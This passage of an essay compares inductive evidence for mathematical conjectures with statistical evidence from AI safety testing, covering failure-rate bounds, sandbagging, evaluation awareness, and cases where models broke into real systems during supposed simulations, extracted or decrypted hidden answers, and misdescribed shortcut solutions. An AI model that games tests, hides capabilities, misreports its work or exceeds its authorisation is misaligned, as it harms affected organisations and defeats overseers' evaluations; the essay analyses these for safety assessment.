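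The Mertens conjecture failed even though the evidence seemed to leave a comfortable margin. It concerns a running total in which each positive whole number scores +1 if it is a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if that number of primes is odd, and 0 if a prime divides it more than once. In 1897 Franz Mertens, who had checked up to 10,000, conjectured that for every n above 1 the total up to n stays between −√n and √n. Computers have since confirmed this up to 10¹⁶, and in that range, after the first few hundred numbers, the total never gets much past 0.6 × √n in either direction. Yet Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that the conjecture is false.

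The running total is again a sum of slow waves, none of which is large enough to break the limit alone. Odlyzko and te Riele proved that enough of them must eventually line up to push the total past 1.06 × √n, but their proof did not identify a specific n. In 1987 János Pintz showed that the first n at which the total breaks the limit has at most about 1.4 × 10⁶⁴ digits.

Gowers gives the example of e^(π√163), which begins 262537412640768743.99999999999925. The number is not an integer, but someone who calculated it to twelve decimal places would see only nines after the decimal point and might reasonably conclude that it was. Advanced number theory shows that it equals 640320³ + 744 plus further terms, all tiny. The first is about −0.00000000000075, which is why the nines stop after the twelfth place.

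### Patterns that end late and patterns that begin late

In all four cases a pattern continued for a long time and then ended. Gowers distinguishes this from a pattern that begins only after a long time, which he finds much harder to imagine. His example is the belief that π is a normal number, meaning that every string of digits appears as often as it would in a random sequence. Computers have calculated 62.8 trillion digits of π without revealing any bias. If π is not normal, some bias probably begins after that point. Gowers argues that any such bias would need a reason, and that almost all the reasons he can imagine would produce a clear bias within the first million digits.

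This distinction seems sound, and the examples suggest why. The small terms in e^(π√163) and the waves in the Mertens conjecture were there from the start and only had to become visible or line up. A bias that began after trillions of digits would need a cause that had left no earlier trace.

The distinction does not protect Goldbach's conjecture, because an exception to it would be a pattern ending late. The conjecture is protected because a larger even number can usually be written as a sum of two primes in more ways, and all of them would have to fail to produce an exception. The margin in the Mertens conjecture does not widen like this, because the total keeps swinging over a similar fraction of √n. Testers who record only passes and failures would miss this difference, so they also need to record how narrowly each case passed and whether the margin is growing.

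### Tests with a known error rate

The Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a large number n is prime, has a definite error rate, unlike checking instances of Goldbach's conjecture. *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran, 2009) discusses the test at length. The tester picks a number smaller than n, called the base, divides n − 1 by 2 until the result is odd, and raises the base to that odd power. The tester then takes the remainder on division by n, and may need to square it a few times, taking the remainder again each time. If n is prime, the first remainder must be 1 or one of the remainders must be n − 1. If neither happens, n is certainly composite. For n = 15 and base 2, the odd power is 7, and 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 8, so the test shows that 15 is composite without finding its factors.

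An odd composite number can pass the test with some bases, but Michael Rabin proved that it fails with at least three quarters of the possible bases. It therefore passes with probability at most 1/4 when the base is chosen at random, and passes every time with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ when k bases are chosen independently at random. This bound is below one in a million for ten bases and below one in a trillion for twenty.

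This bound applies to the chance that a composite number passes. To find the chance that a number which passed is composite, we also need a prior probability. About one in 690 random 300-digit numbers is prime, so the odds start at roughly 690 to 1 that such a number is composite. Twenty passes multiply those odds by at most 4⁻²⁰, which leaves a chance of less than one in a billion that the number is composite.

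As Easwaran points out, nobody has a comparable bound for Goldbach's conjecture. Even if the conjecture is false, a given even number may be very likely to satisfy it, because there could be only one exception. And nobody can pick an even number at random from all of them with equal chances. The Miller–Rabin test avoids both problems. The bases that expose a composite number make up a known share of a finite set, and the tester can sample from the whole set, so the exposing bases cannot all lie beyond the tested range.

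The bound depends on choosing the bases independently of the number. Suppose a program always uses the bases 2, 3, 5 and 7. Four passes with random bases would limit the chance of error to one in 256. But the composite number 3,215,031,751, which is 151 × 751 × 28,351, passes with these four bases every time the program runs. An adversary who knows the program can submit that number. Using more fixed bases does not remove the problem. In 1995 François Arnault constructed a composite number of 397 digits that passes with every prime base below 307. Rabin's theorem still holds for these numbers, since at least three quarters of the possible bases would expose them, but the adversary can choose a number that none of the program's bases expose.

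The philosopher Don Fallis raises a milder form of this worry in an abstract listed by PhilArchive. Computers generate their "random" numbers by fixed rules, so randomised algorithms are not random in practice, and he sees this as a reason to doubt their reliability. The 4⁻ᵏ bound depends on the assumption that the tester chose the bases at random, and no number of passes can confirm that assumption.

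### Whether such evidence should count

Most mathematicians do not accept a series of passed tests as a substitute for proof, however small the error bound. Fallis has argued since the 1990s that they have no good reason to refuse, because every fault they find in probabilistic evidence also occurs in proofs they accept.

Easwaran reviews Fallis's argument that certainty does not separate proofs from probabilistic primality tests. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups ran to about 10,000 pages, no one person had followed all of it, and it almost certainly contained some invalid steps. A primality test can easily have a chance of error below one in a billion. Mathematicians might reply that a proof gives certainty provided nobody has made a mistake, whereas a primality test carried out without mistakes can still give a wrong answer by chance. Fallis answers that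 published proofs often skip steps. For example, Kurt Gödel's first publication of his second incompleteness theorem relied on a step he had not carried out in full, and nobody published a complete proof for decades.

Easwaran accepts all of this for the sake of argument, but claims that deductive proofs still have a property that probabilistic ones lack, which he calls transferability. An argument is transferable if a reader with the right expertise can become convinced of the conclusion just by considering the steps on the page, without having to trust the author. A deductive proof is transferable even if it leaves gaps that experts can fill. A report that a number passed a primality test with twenty bases is not, because the reader also has to believe that the author chose the bases at random. A dishonest author could have tried hundreds of bases on a composite number and reported only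 the twenty that let it pass.

In *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* (2009), Jackson replies that parts of Easwaran's definition of transferability are unsuitable, and that randomised arguments are transferable under any suitable definition. In *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* (2011), Fallis concedes that he had considered only what individual mathematicians want from a proof and overlooked what they need as a community. But he denies that transferability can explain why they completely reject probabilistic proofs. Easwaran claims only to describe what mathematicians accept, and leaves open whether they are right to accept it.

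Fallis seems to be right that a well-run primality test can justify more confidence than a very long proof. Easwaran points out that it also matters who can have that confidence. Only the tester knows how the bases were chosen, so the reader has to take the tester's word for it. A sceptical reader can still pick new bases and repeat the test in seconds. The reviewer of a safety case faces the problem Tang described, that outsiders cannot confirm the test records, and can repeat the hacking exercises only if the company provides access to the model.

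## Testing as evidence for an AI safety claim

The Miller–Rabin test has a known error rate because the tester chooses bases at random from the full set of possible bases. A test of an AI model can also have a known error rate, but only if the tester draws queries at random from those that users will send, the trials are independent, and the tester recognises every unsafe answer. Under these conditions, if p is the share of queries that lead to an unsafe answer, the chance of seeing no unsafe answers in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ.

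If a system fails each independent trial with probability p, the chance that it passes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At a higher failure rate, a clean run would happen less than 5 per cent of the time, so 3/n is the approximate 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after a clean run. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

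For 10,000 clean trials the bound is 3 in 10,000. A developer who wants a bound of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) needs 3 billion clean trials. Such small rates matter because popular services answer so many queries. The table shows how many unsafe answers a service with a billion daily queries would give each day if its true failure rate equaled the bound.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Unsafe answers per day at that rate |
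|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

One unsafe answer a day may be tolerable if most of them do little harm, but a catastrophe needs a much stricter limit. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets that limit at a chance of one in ten million per year. For a service that handles a billion queries a day, this works out to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ per query. Testers would need about 10¹⁹ trials without a failure to establish a rate that low, which is as many queries as the service would handle in 30 million years.

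### Limits that engineers found in 1993

Aircraft engineers had already met this problem. The usual target for flight-critical software was at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed how little evidence a feasible test can add. If an assessor starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate and then sees the software run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only about one half. A year without failure therefore justifies only even odds on a second such year, which falls far short of supporting the billion-hour target.

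Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA also concluded, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), that testing could not feasibly measure the reliability such software needs. Running many copies at once shortens the test, but 10,000 copies would still need more than 11 years to accumulate a billion hours. Some engineers hoped to avoid such long tests by having separate teams write different versions of the same program. If two versions each fail independently in one hour out of 100,000, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli objected that experiments had found versions failing together more often than independence predicts. Confirming independence at such low failure rates would take as much testing as the engineers had hoped to avoid.

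AI testers have an advantage in running many trials, because a language model can answer in seconds and a developer can run many copies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them from tests and training. The transcripts were not a random sample of real use, and some contained failures. A random sample of real use that size, with no failures, would have supported an upper bound of about 6 in a billion on the failure rate. For failure rates of this size, an AI developer can often run enough trials, but making the trials relevant is harder.

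### Conservative Bayesian inference

The rule of three does not give the probability that a system is safe enough. To calculate that, an assessor needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can honestly supply so much detail. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a way to avoid this problem in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method completes the prior in the way least favourable to the system.

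One version of the method takes four inputs:

- p, the highest failure rate the assessor is willing to accept;
- ε, a lower rate that the system may well achieve;
- θ, the assessor's confidence, before the tests, that the true rate is at most ε;
- n, the number of clean trials.

The least favourable assumption is that a good system fails at exactly the rate ε, and that a bad one fails at a rate just above p, which gives it the best chance of passing. Bayes's formula then gives a minimum for the probability that the true rate is at most p:

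θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 (ε) and wants to claim that it is at most 1 in 10,000 (p). After 10,000 trials without a failure, (1 − ε)ⁿ is about 0.905 and (1 − p)ⁿ is about 0.368. The formula gives 0.814 / (0.814 + 0.037), or about 96 per cent confidence in the claim. An assessor who began at 50 per cent would reach only 71 per cent.

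The prior confidence reduces the testing needed. In this case, about 8,300 clean trials are enough to reach 95 per cent confidence, whereas the rule of three requires 30,000 for a 95 per cent bound at the same rate. But the assessor still needs 830 million clean trials if p is one in a billion and ε is one in 10 billion.

Someone also has to justify the 90 per cent figure. An aircraft engineer can cite the design and the record of similar products, but an AI developer who learned what a model can do only by testing it has much less evidence to offer.

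### What a clean run cannot exclude

Both methods assume that an unsafe model would eventually fail if the testers ran enough trials. Let s be the probability that an unsafe model would pass any number of trials because nothing in the test can trigger its fault. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is then at most 1/s. If s is 0.2, the ratio is at most 5, and an assessor who began 90 per cent confident that the model is safe can reach at most 98 per cent, however many trials the testers run. Testing a conjecture has the same kind of limit, because the conjecture may fail only beyond the tested range.

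A test is discriminating if a safe model is much more likely to pass it than an unsafe one, which gives a pass a high likelihood ratio. When an unsafe model would probably pass too, testers gain more by changing the test than by repeating it.

### Trials unlike real use

Testers choose their exercises before release, and these may differ from the queries users later choose. Lee and colleagues note that a model's behaviour varies with its prompts, so a clean result in one setting may not carry over to another. The trials may also not be fully independent. Suppose a tester runs 50 exercises 200 times each, for 10,000 trials, and no trial fails. If the outcome depends mainly on the exercise, the upper bound on the failure rate is closer to 3/50, or 6 per cent, than to 3 in 10,000.

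Testers may also misjudge the results. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). It detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating. Lee and colleagues add that many AI evaluations have no stable ground truth, so evaluators must rely on substitutes such as expert consensus.

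The rule of three gives a weaker bound when testers miss failures. If they recognise only a fraction d of the unsafe answers, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(n × d), so missing half of them doubles it. The testers cannot work out d from the number of failures they caught, so they need a separate check on their grading.

### Skills that testers fail to bring out

An elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does for its testers and what it could do with better prompts, tools or training. If the testers prompted the model badly, hundreds more tests with the same kind of prompt would add little evidence.

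Let e be the probability that the testers would bring out the skill if the model had it. If a model without the skill always fails the exercises, the likelihood ratio of a failure, as evidence that the skill is missing, is 1/(1 − e), which is 2 if e is 0.5 and 10 if e is 0.9. Testers can raise e by using stronger methods than users will have, such as removing safeguards, building special tools or training the model on similar exercises. If the model still fails, a user who can only write prompts is unlikely to do better. Extra training can also lead testers to overestimate the original model, because it may teach the model a skill it did not have.

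Users' methods improve after a model's release, so the sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer. It covers a year of expected gains from better prompts and tools, and additional training with more than 10 per cent of the computing power used for initial training. Once the actual gains exceed the buffer, the developer must prepare a new safety case. This seems sensible, but the size of the buffer is a forecast and needs its own evidence.

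Better prompting may not reveal a model's full capability if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites results showing that models displayed less capability on safety-focused evaluations than on capability-focused ones. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) worried that sandbagging might explain why OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models scored slightly lower than their predecessor on some biology tests. Evaluators cannot tell from the scores alone whether a model lacks a skill or is concealing it.

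### Attackers who search for failures

The average failure rate in ordinary use can greatly understate the risk from someone who is looking for failures. Suppose each attempt to get past a safeguard has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. An attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and can then reuse or share the prompt that worked. If the developer always tests with the same prompts, an attacker can look for one outside that set, much as an adversary can choose a composite number that passes a primality test with predictable bases.

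Testers can also search for failures by concentrating on the queries where a flawed model would be most likely to fail. Suppose a flawed model gives an unsafe answer to one ordinary query in 100,000, but to one in ten queries of a particular risky kind. It would pass 10,000 ordinary trials about 90 per cent of the time, so a clean run has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. It would pass 100 trials of the risky kind less than 0.003 per cent of the time, so a clean run on those has a likelihood ratio of about 38,000.

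The second test is far more discriminating, but it gives no bound on the failure rate in use, because the queries are not a random sample. It is evidence against only the flaw that the testers suspected, so the figure of 38,000 is wrong if they suspected the wrong one. Some failures are also too rare to sample even with a targeted search, and researchers try to estimate how likely these are using heuristic arguments about the network itself.

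### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness would do little to weaken the evidence if developers could show that a model behaves the same way whether or not it treats the situation as a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this property evaluation invariance.

Researchers have measured models' awareness of being tested in several ways. In 2025 Anthropic looked for explicit signs of it in the output of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which included the line "I think you're testing me" (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). The company found such signs in roughly 13 per cent of automated test transcripts, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 Often Spots Its Own Tests, Raising Evaluation Questions*. The outside tester Apollo Research cautioned that this awareness might partly explain the model's low rate of deception.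 Counting explicit remarks can underestimate awareness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

In November 2026, Anthropic also examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading this activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model showed internal signs of treating the situation as a test, and that these signs were connected to a concrete choice it made. Cheema reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

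Evaluation awareness has also risen in OpenAI's models. Apollo Research found it in 41.1 per cent of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz's summary of the card lists more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, a better ability to evade monitoring of the model's reasoning in some tests, and similar scores on most alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz infers that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve. His point about evidence seems right, since the same score has a lower likelihood ratio if an unsafe model has become more likely to achieve it. The two companies' percentages are not comparable, because the tests and definitions differ.

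OpenAI also studies a broader category called metagaming, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it has been given. Researchers can identify such reasoning without deciding whether the model believes it is in a test. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning may not stay visible in the model's written chain of thought.

Measuring how much awareness changes behaviour is a separate task. Cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect for Mythos 5.2. A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests that the effect can be large. Peralice gave models a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, and in some runs began the prompt with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking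 the shortcut from 34 to 7 per cent, but its predecessor Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose the line because it had seemed the most telling change in earlier experiments.

If the runs are independent and these rates are accurate, a single line can make the test much weaker evidence. A model with Fable 5.2's tendency would avoid the shortcut in all ten runs with a probability of about 1.6 per cent (0.66¹⁰) without the line and about 48 per cent (0.93¹⁰) with it. Ten clean runs therefore favour the hypothesis that a model never takes the shortcut over the hypothesis that it has this tendency by a likelihood ratio of about 64 without the line and about 2 with it.

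A blind test removes the cues that would let the model tell the test from ordinary use. The graders should also not know which model they are grading or which result the developer hopes for. Peralice at first took some of Fable 5.2's flagged runs for grading errors, because the model described its solutions as legitimate. On closer inspection, the descriptions did not match the code.

A clean record can count against a model. METR warns that if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, it could become more concerned about catastrophic misalignment, because the models may have learned to evade detection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-behaved model has a 50 per cent chance of getting through months of monitoring without a worrying incident, because it sometimes makes honest mistakes, while a model skilled at evasion has a 90 per cent chance. A spotless record then multiplies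 the odds that the model is well behaved rather than evasive by a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The record lowers those odds whenever the evasive model is more likely to produce it. METR adds that testers cannot resolve this with ordinary tests before release, and need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Simulations that were real

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that several of its Claude models had broken into real systems during supposedly simulated cybersecurity exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises, in which a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that three organisations were affected. The September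 assessment added a fourth incident.

In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It relied on the models' written reasoning, which regularly described the internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository despite clear evidence that the repository was real. When researchers reran the model from chosen points in the transcript with stronger evidence, it acknowledged possible real-world harm more often, but its actions did not change much until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to treat the systems as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned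 in a biased way that justified continuing its task.

In one of the other two July cases, an internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a full replica, and stopped when it recognised its mistake. Its stopping may have been luck, since the model usually continued the attack when researchers reran the case. In the other, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The model attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation.

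Mythos 5 makes it harder to excuse a harmful action in a simulation on the ground that the model knew nobody would be hurt, because a model that wrongly treats real systems as simulated can take the same action for the same reason outside a test. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 per cent. In every case the newer models first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The 30 per cent figure may therefore overstate how often they would do the same on real systems, unless they would find reasons to call those systems simulated too.

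Assessors cannot correct for evaluation awareness by marking every result down by a fixed amount, because its effects vary. A model that recognises a test may behave better, or it may behave more recklessly because it thinks nothing is real. Recognition can also inflate a capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model identified a web-search test and decrypted the test's answers.

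The incidents also show how a low average failure rate can hide a situation in which a model often fails. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The three July incidents involved six runs, or about one transcript in 23,500. Yet Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in most runs of the later exercise. The failures were rare largely because few runs put a model in that kind of situation. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

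One group of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A shared flaw like this undermines several lines of evidence at once. The company's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, so the flaw did not affect every safeguard.

### Measuring the test with planted faults

To calculate a likelihood ratio, an assessor needs to know how often an unsafe model would pass the test. The most direct way to find out is to test models known to be unsafe. Researchers can plant a known kind of fault in some models, mix them with sound ones, and give them all to testers who do not know which are which.

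Suppose testers examine ten sound models and ten faulty ones, and report no fault in nine of the sound models and one of the faulty ones. The likelihood ratio of a clean report is then 0.9/0.1, or 9. If the testers had cleared five of the faulty models, it would be only 1.8. Ten faulty models is a small sample. Even if the testers had caught all ten, the 95 per cent upper bound on their miss rate would be about 26 per cent, so the likelihood ratio could be as low as 0.9/0.26, or about 3.5.

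A model that showed a fault in earlier use can serve the same purpose. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0 per cent. If runs are independent, a model with GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency would have about a two-in-a-million chance of passing 20 in a row. Astra's result is therefore very good evidence that it lacks the same tendency, unless it recognised the test. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI amended it to caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

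By planting faults in a model organism, researchers can measure how well testers find faults of that kind. Applying the result to real faults assumes, by analogy, that they would resemble the planted ones.

Such an experiment would give the company with the new language model direct evidence for the detection claim. The company could train a copy of the model to solve the hard hacking exercises and then to hide that skill. It would give the outside specialists this copy along with several ordinary ones, without telling them how many had been altered. If the specialists found the altered copy within two weeks, their failure to find the skill in the original model would be much stronger evidence that the model lacks it.

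## Heuristic models and consistent predictions in mathematics

The main reason mathematicians doubt that Goldbach's conjecture fails beyond the tested range is a random model of the primes. They treat the primes as if they had been picked at random, work out what would then be likely, and compare the result with the real primes.

### Predicting the number of sums

The model starts from the prime number theorem. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in 13.8. In the simplest version, which Harald Cramér proposed in the 1930s, each number n is "prime" with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others.

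There are 500,000 ways to split 1,000,000 into two positive whole numbers. If each part independently had a 1 in 13.8 chance of being prime, both would be prime in about 2,620 of the pairs. Paseau gives this simple estimate as ½n/ln²n. Primes are more common among the smaller parts, and allowing for this raises the estimate to 3,077.

The true count is 5,402, so the simplest model is badly wrong. It treats the two parts of a pair as unrelated, but small divisors connect them:

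- **Divisibility by 2.** Two independent numbers are both odd a quarter of the time. But 1,000,000 is even, so if one part is odd the other must be too, and both are odd half the time. This doubles the estimate.
- **Divisibility by 3.** Two independent numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. But 1,000,000 leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, so both parts avoid it only if each leaves remainder 2, which happens a third of the time. The correction is (1/3)/(4/9), or 3/4.
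- **Divisibility by 5.** Because 5 divides 1,000,000, both parts avoid being multiples of 5 with probability 4/5, where independence would give 16/25. The correction is 5/4.

Larger primes give corrections closer and closer to 1.

| Step | Predicted number of sums |
|---|---|
| Density of 1 in 13.8 throughout | 2,620 |
| Density that varies with size | 3,077 |
| Correction for 2 (× 2) | 6,154 |
| Correction for 3 (× 3/4) | 4,616 |
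| Correction for 5 (× 5/4) | 5,770 |
| Corrections for all larger primes (× 0.939) | 5,417 |
| **True count** | **5,402** |

The corrected prediction is off by 15, or 0.3 per cent. The corrections have a visible effect even among small numbers. Both 3 and 5 divide 90, so the model predicts more than twice as many sums for 90 as for 88 or 92. 90 actually has nine, while 88 and 92 have four each.

Hardy and Littlewood conjectured the general formula behind this calculation. Paseau notes that mathematicians have proved the corresponding formula for sums of three or more primes. A proof for sums of two primes would establish Goldbach's conjecture for all sufficiently large even numbers.

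### Why the count is better evidence than the sum

The fact that 1,000,000 is a sum of two primes barely supports Goldbach's conjecture, since it would almost certainly be true even if the conjecture were false. The count is a much harder test of the model. Suppose someone who rejects the model thinks every count from 1 to 10,000 is equally likely. They would give the count about a 3 per cent chance of falling within 150 of the prediction. If the model is right, the chance is about 96 per cent, since a random count with an average of 5,417 typically varies by about 74 in either direction. The likelihood ratio is then about 32. The range is invented, but any view that allows widely different counts gives a similar result.

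This evidence directly supports the model, which in turn supports Goldbach's conjecture. For an even number near 4 × 10¹⁸, the model predicts at least 1.4 × 10¹⁵ sums of two primes. Under the model, the chance that there are none is 1 divided by a number with more than 600 trillion digits. This chance shrinks so quickly for larger even numbers that the total for all of them is still negligible.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, distinguish two sources of uncertainty in such estimates. One is chance, the variation to expect if the model is right. The other is defeasibility, the possibility that someone will find a connection between quantities the model treats as independent. The paper gives the example of pairs x and x + 1 that are both prime. The simplest model predicts infinitely many such pairs, with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive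 numbers is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. The tiny probability for Goldbach's conjecture covers only chance, and nearly all the remaining doubt is about the model, so that figure is not the probability that the conjecture is false.

### Support from more general hypotheses

If the model makes Goldbach's conjecture almost certain, the model can hardly be more probable than the conjecture, so it is unclear how the model can raise anyone's confidence in the conjecture. Gowers replies that people may have judged the two separately. Suppose someone gives the conjecture a probability of 0.8 from the checks alone, then sees the model's predictions succeed and gives the model a probability of 0.99. Their estimate of 0.8 left out the evidence for the model, so to be consistent they must raise it to about 0.99.

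The model can deserve such confidence because many more of its predictions can be tested. It also predicts the number of twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. Christiano and colleagues report that the known corrections raise the simplest estimate by about 30 per cent. The corrected model predicts 3,425,308 pairs below one billion, and the actual number is 3,424,506. This comparison might have revealed an error in the model even if the Goldbach counts had all looked right.

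The model also predicts infinitely many twin primes, which nobody has proved. *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (韩, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Su Weijie, working with an AI model, showed that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186. Even if mathematicians assume a strong unproved conjecture, current methods lower this bound only to 6.

The model also predicted the Riemann hypothesis. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains the hypothesis to mean that the number of primes up to n differs from the random model's prediction by little more than √n. The recent proof confirms this for every n.

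Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that Cramér's model justifies about 30 per cent of the conjectures. If the model contained an error, the conjectures it justifies would all lose support together.

Physicists' work on self-avoiding walks gives similar support. Such a walk moves one step at a time on a square grid and never visits a point twice. Physicists predict that a walk of n steps ends, on average, about n^(3/4) units from its start, or 1,000 units for 10,000 steps. Some of their derivations use methods that mathematicians consider invalid, such as letting the number of dimensions tend to zero. When Gowers wrote in 2023, the best proved lower bound on this average distance was about n^(1/4), or 10 units for 10,000 steps.

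Experiments agree with the physicists' predictions. Mathematicians have also proved that the n^(3/4) estimate follows from conformal invariance, the hypothesis that the large-scale statistics of these walks stay the same under transformations that preserve angles. This makes the estimate easier to assess, because a critic can dispute one definite hypothesis instead of a series of dubious steps.

### The invisible fence

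Consistent predictions also support the belief that P is not equal to NP. A problem is in P if an algorithm can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in that a fast algorithm for any of them would give one for every problem in NP.

Gowers quotes an argument by Aaronson that P does not equal NP. Researchers have proved that thousands of problems are NP-complete and have found fast algorithms for thousands of others. If even one problem belonged to both groups, P would equal NP. No problem has been found in both, as if an "invisible fence" kept the groups apart.

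For the problem 3-SAT, we know exactly where approximation becomes hard. A 3-SAT puzzle has variables that can be true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause states three conditions on different variables, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true", and at least one of the three must hold. If you set the variables at random, each clause has a 1/8 chance of failing, because all three of its conditions must fail. You therefore satisfy 7/8 of the clauses (87.5 per cent) on average, and a fast algorithm can always do at least as well. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger share, such as 87.6 per cent, is as hard as any problem in NP, even just for puzzles with a perfect solution. If a fast algorithm could do it, P would equal NP.

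The failure of familiar algorithms to solve NP-complete problems quickly is good evidence that no algorithm of a familiar kind can. It is weaker evidence against an algorithm unlike any that researchers know, because the familiar ones would fail whether or not such an algorithm existed.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026 makes this a serious possibility. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve 3-SAT with n variables grows exponentially in n. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. OpenAI had announced its own refutation a day earlier. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No experiment could therefore have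 revealed its advantage over exhaustive search.

Neither algorithm is fast enough to put 3-SAT in P, but in response to them Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, lowered his confidence that P is not equal to NP from 97 to 95 per cent. He raised it to 96 per cent after AI models proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture in November. In odds, he moved from about 32 to 1 down to 19 to 1, then up to 24 to 1.

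### What "probably true" means for a conjecture

Gowers thinks such judgements depend on a no-coincidence principle: every outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. A huge even number that isn't the sum of two primes would be such a coincidence, because every way of splitting it in two would have to include a number that isn't prime. His no-miracle principle extends this to surprises that can't naturally be given a probability. For example, if P equalled NP, the ease of multiplying two primes would guarantee an easy way to recover them from their product, and that would also need a reason.

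On this account, calling Goldbach's conjecture "probably true" means that it could fail only through a miracle, that the miracle would need a reason, and that such a reason probably doesn't exist. The last "probably" means that few apparent miracles of this kind turn out to have a reason, and so few happen.

The account also explains why the counts matter so much. Late failures like that of the Mertens conjecture have a familiar kind of cause, and the accurate counts rule out most causes of that kind. For Goldbach's conjecture to fail, something would have to leave the random model correct for every even number examined so far but make it completely wrong for a larger one.

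### Choosing the class

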